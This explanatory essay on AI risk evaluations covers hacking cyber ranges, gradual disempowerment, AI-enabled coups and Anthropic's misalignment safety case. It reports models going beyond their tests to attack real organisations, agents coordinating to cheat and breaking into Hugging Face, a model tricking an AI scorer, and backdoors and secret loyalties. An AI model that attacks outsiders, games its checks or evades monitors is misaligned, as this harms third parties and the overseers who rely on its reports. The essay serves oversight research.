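The test was also easier than an attack on a real company would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons: the safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. The error makes it hard to tell how the models would have done from the intended starting point. If Sol's runs had the same error, the extra access probably can't explain the whole result, since Sol still failed every time.

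The absence of defenders may matter more. Suppose a security team has a 10 percent chance (an invented number) of noticing and stopping the attack each hour. An attack that takes 15.4 hours would then succeed about 20 percent of the time, and one that takes 42.6 hours would succeed about 1 percent of the time. Both Astra models had perfect scores on Zero Energy, but the newer one would be nearly 18 times as likely to succeed against this team. A real team wouldn't be equally alert every hour, and a model might work more quietly if it had evidence that someone was watching.

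There is some evidence on whether it could. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, reports average scores on three kinds of short challenge. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94, and 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85. The smallest improvement was in evading detection, from 51 percent to 52. Zero Energy didn't require this skill because nobody was watching.

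### What the result supports about "Critical"

OpenAI had already given both Astra models its Critical rating for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new strategies for a complete attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

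According to Constantin, the institute said its results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the threshold. The results support the second condition much better than the first. The models planned and completed whole attacks, and they couldn't have relied on a route left by the designers. The results are also more convincing than another internal test would be, because they come from outside OpenAI.

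It is less clear whether Zero Energy was hardened enough. The network was set up with many standard defensive practices, but it had no defenders and the models had too much access. Irregular judged that attackers could do meaningful damage to real systems with GPT-6 Astra, but it saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. OpenAI's definition uses the word "hardened" without "fully", so both the institute and Irregular could be right.

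The first condition is less settled. Zero Energy was a single simulated company, so the result can't show what a model would do against many real critical systems, such as those that run power stations or hospitals. It also doesn't show how many people could cause such damage with the public version.

These gaps matter less for OpenAI's own decisions than for a hospital deciding how much to spend on defense. In August, OpenAI tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Waiting for a test with real defenders would have meant developing a possibly dangerous model under weaker controls. The hospital, however, needs to know how likely an attack is to succeed against its own network.

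### Finding flaws and exploiting them

To break into software, a hacker has to find a flaw and work out how to exploit it. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. After that, in June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence on how well the model finds and exploits flaws.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from three to 13 months. Some skeptics had thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, partly because they looked at tests of an earlier version of it or at nearly saturated tests.

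The evidence on finding flaws was much harder to interpret. Among 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws reported in May 2026 was about 3.6 times the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model to find flaws, and organizations might have found that many more just by searching more, even with a model no better than the old one. To measure the model's contribution, someone would have to give the old and new models the same budget and code.

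A test on curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, comes close to such a comparison. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This suggests that the earlier tools had already found most of what Mythos Preview could find in curl, although new flaws are unusually hard to find there. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious.

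How much the uncertainty matters depends on the attacker. The attackers in the NCSC's November account used known weaknesses, so they didn't need to find new ones, but faster exploitation would help them strike before their victims installed a fix. A state that wants to break into a well-maintained system may need a flaw nobody else knows about, so the unclear half of Epoch AI's review matters more for that attacker. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks.

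The tests of exploitation soon had problems too. In ExploitBench, models receive descriptions of 41 real flaws in a component of web browsers and try to exploit them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent, according to OpenAI, so the test is saturated. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. The first score is still relevant to attacks on victims who are slow to install fixes, but the second is a better guide to attacks on up-to-date systems.

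### The assumption that failed in summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute disclosed that models taking hacking tests had acted against real people or organizations (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

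The evaluators had assumed that the test environment was safe and that only a human would choose the target, although the test included no human attacker to do so. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains how the institute's threat model contributed to the mistake. AISI gave the models open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. Both choices were common practice.

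In March the institute had published a test of whether AI agents can break out of their isolated environments, so it had taken that danger seriously. In July its models stayed inside the isolated environment and acted through the internet connection they had been given. OpenAI's models had first broken out of theirs, so stronger isolation would have helped OpenAI more than the institute.

The institute found the behavior in 10 of 122 runs. Nine were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 (21 percent) and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 percent). These rates are poor estimates of how the models would behave elsewhere, partly because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. The institute found no evidence of real harm.

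Several conditions made the behavior more likely. The task was hard, nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. But some models acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The institute also could not tell when the models understood that their actions were real.

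Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new models. That explanation is more plausible for a company selling a model than for the institute, which had to admit that it had failed to monitor its own test. The missing instructions are a better reason for caution, because without them the models broke no explicit rule. Human security testers also normally work within a written scope, but few would need written instructions not to attack strangers to finish an exercise.

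A higher score on a hacking test would not have been a reliable warning. OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical, and Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet it was one of the two models that acted against outsiders. Martin reports that in most of the summer's cases the models used basic methods to get in. For this kind of harm, which actions a model will take may matter more than whether it can defeat a hardened network.

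OpenAI's Critical threshold describes a model that can carry out an attack "given only a high level desired goal". This fits a threat model in which a person decides on the attack, but the model has to choose the intermediate steps itself, and those steps can include attacking targets the person never had in mind.

OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model combining hacking ability with autonomy could undermine the safeguards against other risks, but OpenAI had not built its own tests around this warning. The warning also applies to evaluations, because a biology test depends on the same isolation and monitoring as a hacking test.

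### How evaluators changed their practice

The institute no longer grants internet access by default and now requires evaluators to justify it. It is adding finer network controls to its ranges, monitoring that can stop a run in progress, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. It also wants evaluators to plan for a capable model trying to go beyond its task, so that safety doesn't depend on the model staying within it. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

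OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It moved testing to isolated environments with restricted network access and began monitoring the model's written reasoning during training and evaluation. It also promised to recommend security controls to outside testers. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a new requirement that the model pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI uses it internally. Previously, testers could give a model tools and a target before anyone had checked how it would behave with them.

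Evaluators have to choose these precautions before running a hacking test, when they don't yet know how capable the model is. They therefore have to plan for the most capable model it might plausibly turn out to be.

Without internet access, though, the test is less like a real attack. An evaluator could supply tools in advance or build a simulated internet, but would then have to predict what the model will need. The institute has kept at least one permissive setting, since it still disabled the safeguards for the Zero Energy runs.

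AISI has also begun to test for the behavior that surprised it, attacking outside software without permission. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra did this more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. The model may have recognized some of the simulations as tests, so the rate in real work could be higher or lower. But unlike a score on Zero Energy, the rate measures which targets the model chooses for itself.

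## Routes to catastrophe that current evaluations leave out

The UK AI Security Institute began testing for unauthorized attacks only after models had carried some out in its own tests, apparently without doing real harm. Evaluators can't count on a harmless warning for every danger, and several groups of researchers have tried to work out in advance which routes to catastrophe the usual tests would miss.

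### Why a route gets left out

Evaluators sometimes plan for the wrong actor. Most published tests assume a novice, a criminal or a misaligned model. CSIS wants American agencies to develop separate tests for novices, experts, organizations and states. Insiders get less attention than outsiders, and the company that built the model gets even less. Developers design safeguards to stop customers from misusing a model, but the company's leaders can have them switched off.

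Evaluators can also test the wrong unit, usually one model working alone when the harm would come from many systems interacting. Their tests can also be too short. A run on a cyber range takes hours or days, and the longest biology trial took eight weeks, while some harms could build up over decades. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. None of these disruptions would have to cross a developer's severity threshold.

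Some harms can come from a model that is widely used but not unusually capable. A model that does ordinary office work a little more cheaply than a person might never reach a capability threshold, yet it could transform the economy if every company used it.

| Cause of the omission | What evaluators usually assume | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actor | The attacker is an outsider or the model itself | A company's leaders use its unguarded models to seize power |
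| Wrong unit | One model causes the harm | Trading agents set off a crash by reacting to one another |
| Wrong timescale | The harm is a single event | Citizens lose political influence over decades |
| No unusual ability needed | Danger begins when a model becomes exceptional | Cheap, competent AI replaces most paid work |

A reasonable definition can also exclude a route to catastrophe. The Frontier Risk Report, METR's May 2026 study of agents inside four AI companies, concerned rogue deployments, which by definition nobody has approved. This leaves out agents that managers have knowingly put in charge of hiring or spending, which could undermine human control more indirectly. Rogue deployments are easier to investigate because staff can search a company's computers for unapproved agents, but no such search would show whether managers still make the real decisions.

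### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people to function. People exert some control on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. They have further influence because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

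The pathway runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, and companies that insist on close human oversight lose out to those that don't.
2. People earn less from work, so they have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what they need. Pay for work had made up about 60 percent of the American economy for over a century.
3. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and use AI in their bureaucracies, police and armies. They depend less on their citizens and have less to lose by ignoring them.
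4. Companies use their growing wealth to win laws and public support for more automation, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.
5. People can no longer influence important decisions. In the worst case, they can't afford basic necessities.

In a milder version, people stay rich but lose their influence. Either version could happen even if every model involved followed its instructions, passed its alignment evaluations and stayed below every capability threshold.

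The step about governments draws on rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens. Norway has a great deal of oil money and a healthy democracy, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. Rentier states are therefore decent evidence that governments that don't need taxpayers are slower to grant rights, but weaker evidence that an established democracy would take rights away.

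Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments responded by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, people would come to depend on the government for their income just as the government stopped depending on them. Voters could still remove a government that treated them badly, as long as elections and other democratic institutions remained effective without the economic pressures that helped create them.

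*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while companies still needed people for a third of all work, workers would keep much of their bargaining power. Rapid advances in mathematics and programming give the assumption some support, but they are weak evidence about when AI could replace nurses or electricians.

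Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring most of this pathway in society instead of in models. They suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. They would also track the complexity of new laws, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. Some of these measures are hard to define. For example, if a manager approves 98 of every 100 recommendations from an AI system, a statistician could attribute those decisions to either the manager or the AI.

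Wages could be a misleading warning sign. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for most of the time that AI is taking over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

A few of the proposals do test models, for example on how well they can influence people emotionally or invent new ideologies. Nobody yet knows what level would be dangerous on any of these measures, and Kulveit and colleagues list such tipping points among the open research questions.

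### Seizing power with AI

A much faster route is a coup. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of government or military leader replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
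- The leaders of an AI company secretly train models to be loyal to them. The models pass security tests, go into service in the army or government, and act later.
- A few executives or officials keep the most powerful models to themselves and use them for hacking, strategy, weapons development or persuasion.

The main obstacle in most coups is getting enough people to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues similarly note that even dictatorships need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders.

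As an example with invented numbers, suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 officers, and each has an 80 percent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, all 20 will agree about 1 percent of the time. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance rises to about 33 percent. Real officers watch one another and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, so the true figures would differ. The AI systems in this example only need to be able to do an officer's job. They are dangerous because they always obey, which developers usually consider a good trait.

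Evaluators could test whether a model would help someone take or keep power illegally by placing it in a simulated ministry or army and ordering it to arrest judges or ignore an election result. They would need to vary who gives the order and include the model's own developer. The results would be hard to score, because a lawful army can't use a model that refuses too readily, and in a real crisis both sides may claim to be the legal government.

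CSIS suggests testing whether the people involved can still exercise meaningful judgment when AI ranks threats and shortens the time for decisions. American defense policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That rule protects against a coup only if the humans have time to think and are willing to say no.

Secret loyalties are harder to detect. A model trained to obey a particular person might behave normally until it received a signal that only that person knew. Evaluators would be very unlikely to find the signal by chance, so they would also have to examine the training data and the records of who changed the model. Davidson and coauthors recommend such audits, rules against misuse that companies enforce on their own projects, and wider access to the most advanced systems.

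Existing tests of hacking and persuasion cover some of the abilities a plotter would use, but developers interpret the scores by considering what customers might do with the model. A company can reasonably conclude that strong safeguards make a powerful hacking model safe to sell, but those safeguards don't protect against an executive who can remove them. To assess that threat, it would be more useful to know how far the company's internal models are ahead of anything its rivals or the government can use.

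Coups have happened many times, so this route needs no new kind of motive. It is less certain that governments would automate their armies and bureaucracies enough for a handful of people to control them. Competition between states gives governments a reason to automate, but a ruler might hesitate to hand an army to software that someone else built.

### Failures among interacting agents

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers tested their systems in isolation, usually with a malicious human user in mind, even though agents would soon be interacting with one another. They described three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals end up worse off than they needed to be. In collusion, agents cooperate when they ought to compete, for instance by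 keeping prices high.

Researchers demonstrated miscoordination by training one driving model on American rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left. The trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without this training. The researchers chose rules that clash, so the experiment can't show how often real agents would fail in this way. But each model would presumably have passed a driving test in its own country, so testing them separately would probably have missed the problem.

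Another of their experiments concerns the common safety measure of using one AI to check another. The researchers trained a small model on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to trick language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When told that another model would do the scoring, it tried to trick the scorer in 4 percent of cases, and managed to get a score of 1,000 on a scale that stopped at 10. It never tried this when told that people would do the scoring. The model was weak and had been trained on descriptions of the trick, so the 4 percent isn't a useful estimate for today's systems. However, a test with only human scorers would have missed the behavior.

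Combined models can also exceed a threshold that each falls below on its own. Hammond and colleagues describe research in which a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker model with fewer safeguards together completed harmful tasks far more often than either did alone. An evaluator who tested each model separately could have rated both as safe.

Even if agents never communicate, a shared weakness can turn small failures into a large one. Suppose that 1,000 companies each use an AI agent that has a 1 percent chance of failing badly each day. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail each day, and the other 990 companies can help cover for the ones affected. If all 1,000 agents run on the same model and fail for the same reason, they all fail at once on about one day in 100. A test of one agent would measure a 1 percent failure rate in both cases.

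Agents have since coordinated without anyone telling them to. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI models in training received accidentally impossible tasks and used shared computer systems to coordinate their cheating. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used while breaking into Hugging Face. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. Some posed as the site's administrator by using a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "e".

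The agents in these incidents were trying to finish tasks, and nothing suggests that they had formed a lasting collective with goals of its own. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no group of advanced agents that had done so in a way that posed an obvious risk, and called discussion of such groups speculative. The incidents are much better evidence for the more modest claim that groups of agents find ways to cheat that a test of a single agent would not reveal.

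Evaluators could run the same task with one agent and with many, vary the mix of models, and add a hostile agent to see whether the others still cooperate safely. *Colosseum* (2026) is early work on auditing for collusion. But running many copies of a leading model is expensive, and it is hard to build a simulated economy realistic enough for results to carry over to the real one. Rival companies would also have to let their agents interact before release, which they may resist for commercial reasons. A government institute could host such tests, since it already receives models from several developers.

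### Whether leaving a route out is a fault

Criticizing a set of evaluations for leaving out a route to catastrophe is fair only if the route is plausible, a test of the model could detect it, and nothing else would detect it in time.

Gradual disempowerment mostly fails the condition about testing, because a company could study its latest model for a year without learning how much of the economy AI controls. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* places much of the work of managing this risk downstream of AI development, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs. Statistical agencies, regulators and legislatures are better placed to do that work than the people who test models for hacking ability.

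These institutions need information that AI companies have, such as how many purchases agents make without a person's approval. A developer can reasonably leave gradual disempowerment out of its model tests, but it has a much weaker excuse for withholding the data others would need to track it.

Leaving out secret loyalties is harder to defend. An outsider without access to the model and its training records has almost no chance of finding one, and courts can't be relied on to punish a coup that succeeds. Testing whether a model obeys unlawful orders from its developer would also take fairly little extra work, because developers already test which customer requests their models refuse. The developer has a conflict of interest, so someone else should choose the orders and see the results.

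The safeguards against harm from interacting agents depend on where the agents interact. Financial regulators already have tools such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply, and they can adjust the rules after a small crash. The law is less prepared for other harms. If neither the developer nor the user could reasonably have expected what an agent did, both may escape liability. When the agents all run on one company's computers, usually only that company can test them, and OpenAI's experience suggests that fixing individual weaknesses as they appear isn't enough.

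Adding tests makes false alarms more likely. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a developer that runs five tests on a harmless model has about a 23 percent chance of getting at least one. With 20 tests, the chance is about 64 percent. The developer could require stronger evidence before acting on an alarm, but it would then miss more real dangers. Evaluators also have limited time, and an expert in laboratory trials can't easily switch to studying elections.

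Testing speculative routes may also take resources from testing better supported ones. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, and biologists have run trials with people in real laboratories. The case for gradual disempowerment consists of a chain of argument, some economic statistics and historical comparisons. It makes sense to spend most of a testing budget where the evidence is better, though a route nobody studies will always look poorly supported. A few weeks of exploratory work costs far less than a laboratory trial and could show whether a neglected route deserves a proper test.

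Some critics make the opposite complaint, that developers and governments already give too much attention to hypothetical catastrophes while people suffer from sexual deepfakes, fraud and chatbots that encourage delusions. Work on the two kinds of harm does compete for money and staff, especially at an organization as small as the American testing center. Evaluators also don't need a contested threat model to show that the present harms are possible, because they are already happening.

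More testing before release isn't always the right response to present harms. With sexual images of children, much of the problem is getting companies to adopt safeguards that already exist. New tests would be more useful for chatbots that encourage delusions, because the damage may appear only after weeks of conversation, and most evaluations end long before that. Evaluators who learned to run longer studies for this purpose could use the same methods to find out whether people gradually stop questioning an AI system's decisions.

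## Stating the assumptions behind an evaluation

A reader can notice a missing route to catastrophe only if the developer has said which routes it considered. AI companies publish frameworks that list the threats they track and the levels of ability that would worry them, and system cards that report scores. But the companies often don't explain why a particular score would mark the threshold, which tests the conclusion depended on, or what result would have changed it.

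### Scores without reasons

By mid-2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were using dangerous-capability evaluations to argue that their models were not too dangerous, but it was often unclear how the scores supported that conclusion.

| Developer and subject | Conclusion | Published evidence | What a reader could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats | o3 nearly saturated one test and matched or beat experts on three others | Why o3 was not already past the cusp |
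| OpenAI, hacking | Its models did not do well enough on professional-level puzzles | One of them, Deep Research, solved 70 percent | What score would have been dangerous |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently help with the key stages | Six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison | Whether the model was weaker than an expert, or safe despite being stronger |
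| Anthropic, hacking | Claude Opus 4 did not have dangerous abilities | On three simulated networks it did "generally" better than an older model that had passed two of them | How many of the three it passed |

None of this shows that the models were dangerous. But when a model matches experts on a weapons-related test, its developer needs to explain why it is still safe, whereas a very low score is itself some evidence of safety. Google DeepMind's models, for example, scored low enough on hacking tests to be fairly reassuring, even though the company did not publish the thresholds it used to judge the scores.

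The reports also said too little about how the companies had tested. Google DeepMind first scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research, based on a single attempt. When it later allowed several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72.

The need for secrecy doesn't explain most of these gaps. A company would hardly help an attacker by saying that it would have added safeguards if its model had scored above 60 percent on some test. A company may reasonably have its experts weigh all the evidence together instead of relying on any single score, but those experts could still name the two or three results that mattered most.

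Some reports have improved a lot since then. Bowman and colleagues published their sabotage report in October 2025 as practice for obligations Anthropic might have later, and they released an internal review and a review by METR with it. METR (2025) had seen both redacted and unredacted drafts and asked for more unpublished evidence. Both documents went through several revisions as a result.

METR has also become more explicit about what its judgments depend on. Its summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) shows that the assessment relied heavily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. The other main evidence was background on trends and earlier models, and METR ran a few complementary tests of its own. METR disclosed that Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off on it. For the earlier Mythos 5, METR (2026) acknowledged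 that 38 of its hardest software tasks could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

Anthropic made a similar admission about Model 2, an internal model slightly more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. There is some reason to believe admissions like this because they weaken the company's own case.

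### Declare and justify

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) proposed that regulators require any developer that relies on evaluations to list its assumptions, justify each one and let outside experts review the justifications. A developer that couldn't justify its assumptions could still run the tests and learn from them, but it could not cite the results as evidence of safety.

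They identify three assumptions behind the claim that an existing model lacks dangerous abilities, and they are more hopeful about misuse than about a model that acts on its own.

| Assumption | If the threat is a person misusing the model | If the threat is the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model includes every relevant route to harm | Possibly justifiable, with help from experts on the threat | Much harder, because a model may notice routes that people miss |
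| A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one | Possibly justifiable | Unclear how, because a model may have an inhuman way of doing the dangerous task |
| Testers brought out enough of the model's ability | Possibly justifiable, if testers have better access than attackers | Unclear how, because testers would need to find nearly everything the model can do |

Misuse is easier to evaluate because evaluators only have to match human attackers at finding routes to harm and drawing out the model's capabilities. They can also give themselves an advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by retraining the model, while the public gets only monitored access.

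That advantage lasts only as long as the developer controls the model. If anyone can download the weights, attackers can retrain the model too, and they have years to do it. Barnett and Thiergart's optimism about misuse therefore applies best to attackers who access the model through the developer's service.

Developers also use tests of today's models to argue that they will have enough warning before a future model becomes dangerous. The usual plan is to look for a milder precursor ability and stop when a model shows it. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this plan. The developer has to anticipate the threats from the next models, choose precursors that a model must have before it can become dangerous, test for them with valid tasks, and elicit them fully. The gap between precursor and danger must be large enough for tests to catch a model before it crosses it. The developer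 must also track everything that makes models more capable and use it to forecast accurately.

Only the tracking seemed feasible to them at the time. Some sequences are plausible. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can hide a backdoor in complicated code. But they thought nobody could rigorously show that a precursor must come first.

The size of the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability matters because developers test only at intervals. Suppose a developer tests a model after 100 units of training computation and again after 200. If the precursor appears at 110 units and the dangerous ability at 165, the developer will discover both at the second test. To be sure of catching the precursor first, it would have to test at least once for every 50 percent increase in computation, and then stop training before the dangerous ability appeared.

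Barnett and Thiergart suggest that regulation could halt development if tests reveal too high a chance of danger, or if the developer fails to list its assumptions or can't justify them. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold "with very high probability". They also believe that nobody can yet justify the assumptions about autonomous models, so a regulator who agreed with them would presumably have to stop work on the most advanced models immediately. Someone who thinks a misaligned model could end civilization may find that acceptable, but then the main disagreement is over how likely the catastrophe is and who should bear the burden of proof.

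The proposal also calls for a halt rather readily when a developer can't justify its assumptions. A low score is then no longer reassuring, but the model might be safe for other reasons, such as tight limits on what it can access. A regulator could instead require the developer to act as if the model had the dangerous ability, as Anthropic chose to do when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This works fairly well for misuse, because a company can filter requests and guard the weights, but less well for a misaligned model inside the company, where nobody is sure which safeguards would be enough.

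A strict halting rule would also give companies a strong reason to sound more certain than they are. Under such a rule, Anthropic's admission that its task-based tests had stopped registering improvements could have been grounds for stopping its work. The outside experts would therefore need enough access to find the weak assumptions themselves.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the fullest example of a company stating its assumptions. It covers the company's models as of July 15 and deals with misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is structured as a safety case, which breaks one conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a critic can dispute a specific claim.

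The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) titled its first two claims "Prior expectations" and "Alignment assessment", which are kinds of evidence. The headings in the August edition are full statements that could turn out to be false.

Anthropic considers a model that uses its access inside an organization to make a later catastrophe more likely. It lists eight pathways:

- holding back effort on safety research in general
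- sabotaging particular safety projects
- leaving backdoors in code for future misaligned models
- poisoning the training data of future models
- copying itself to outside computers and operating there
- running inside Anthropic without permission
- undermining research at other AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

The argument then adds up the expected harm:

total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

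For the first term, Anthropic separates misalignment it already knows about from unknown misalignment. It divides the unknown kind into "pervasive", which would affect a model's behavior in many situations, and "context-dependent", which would appear only under narrow conditions. For each of the three resulting kinds,

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

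Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that these equations are true by definition and that it is hard to know what to put in them. Anthropic mostly uses words like "low" and "somewhat likely", and supports them with eight claims.

| Claim | Main grounds |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence | In tests, models are bad at planning without writing it down and at hiding their actions |
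| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The misbehavior Anthropic has seen was mostly an attempt to do well at a task |
| 3. Unknown severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models with similar training showed none, and neither did Anthropic's alignment tests |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar evidence, held with less confidence, and a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe |
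| 5. Someone is likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would probably have to try many times, and Anthropic would probably notice at least once |
| 6. Someone is somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Anthropic is not confident, and relies more on Claim 3 |
| 7. Threat modeling is sufficient | Anthropic tried to think of every serious pathway |
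| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | It would be hard to do unnoticed, and few people would have a motive |

Several of these claims depend on Claim 1. If models can misbehave without leaving evidence, the absence of evidence in earlier models means little, and there is little reason to expect that a repeated attempt would be caught. Anthropic acknowledges this dependence and lists stronger covert capabilities as the first limitation of its argument.

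A case whose claims depend on the same assumption is weaker than the number of claims suggests. Suppose three claims each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, that chance could be 1 in 10.

### Whether eight pathways are enough

Claim 7 is the most relevant to threat models because it covers everything outside the list. Stating this assumption is useful, since developers usually don't, but Anthropic's grounds for it are weak. The company thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and came up with these eight pathways. For each pathway, Anthropic argues either that a model is unlikely to take it or that the company would notice and respond in time.

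To see how much depends on Claim 7, suppose Anthropic had put the risk through the eight pathways at 0.1 percent (an invented figure). Leaving engineered misalignment aside, the full risk is 0.1 percent divided by the eight pathways' share of it. That comes to 0.11 percent if their share is 90 percent, and 0.5 percent if it is 20 percent. Anthropic could study the eight pathways in detail without learning what share of the risk they account for.

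Mowshowitz considers the list useful and necessary but rejects Claim 7. He thinks handling the eight listed dangers is good evidence about unlisted ones only if the eight are like a "held out test set", the examples that machine learning researchers keep out of training so that they can test a model on something new. The eight don't meet that condition, because Anthropic had these pathways in mind when it built its safeguards.

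This is a strong objection to Claim 7, though some safeguards also work against dangers nobody listed. For example, restricting what a company's models can access makes many kinds of sabotage harder, including kinds the company never thought of.

Mowshowitz also criticizes what Anthropic left out. The misalignment argument covers deliberate harm but not sloppy code or honest mistakes. He argues that most of the damage in the events leading up to OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in was incidental, including damage to the company's own training process. He also finds it odd that Anthropic did not list hacking as a main threat. Because Anthropic wrote down its exclusions, readers can compare them with what went wrong that summer.

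Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. It cited recent security incidents and its greater uncertainty, but suggested that its arguments would probably still support "very low". A "very low" rating is hard to reconcile with Claim 8, because if the risk from engineered misalignment alone is low, the total can't be very low.

### METR's reservations

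In October 2026, METR published an outside assessment of the argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This makes the conclusion short-lived, since models keep getting more capable.

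They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. If Anthropic would probably have given a more dangerous model the same rating, the rating is weak evidence that this one is safe.

Examples withheld from the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could therefore have been too reassured.

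The review also has limits. METR worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

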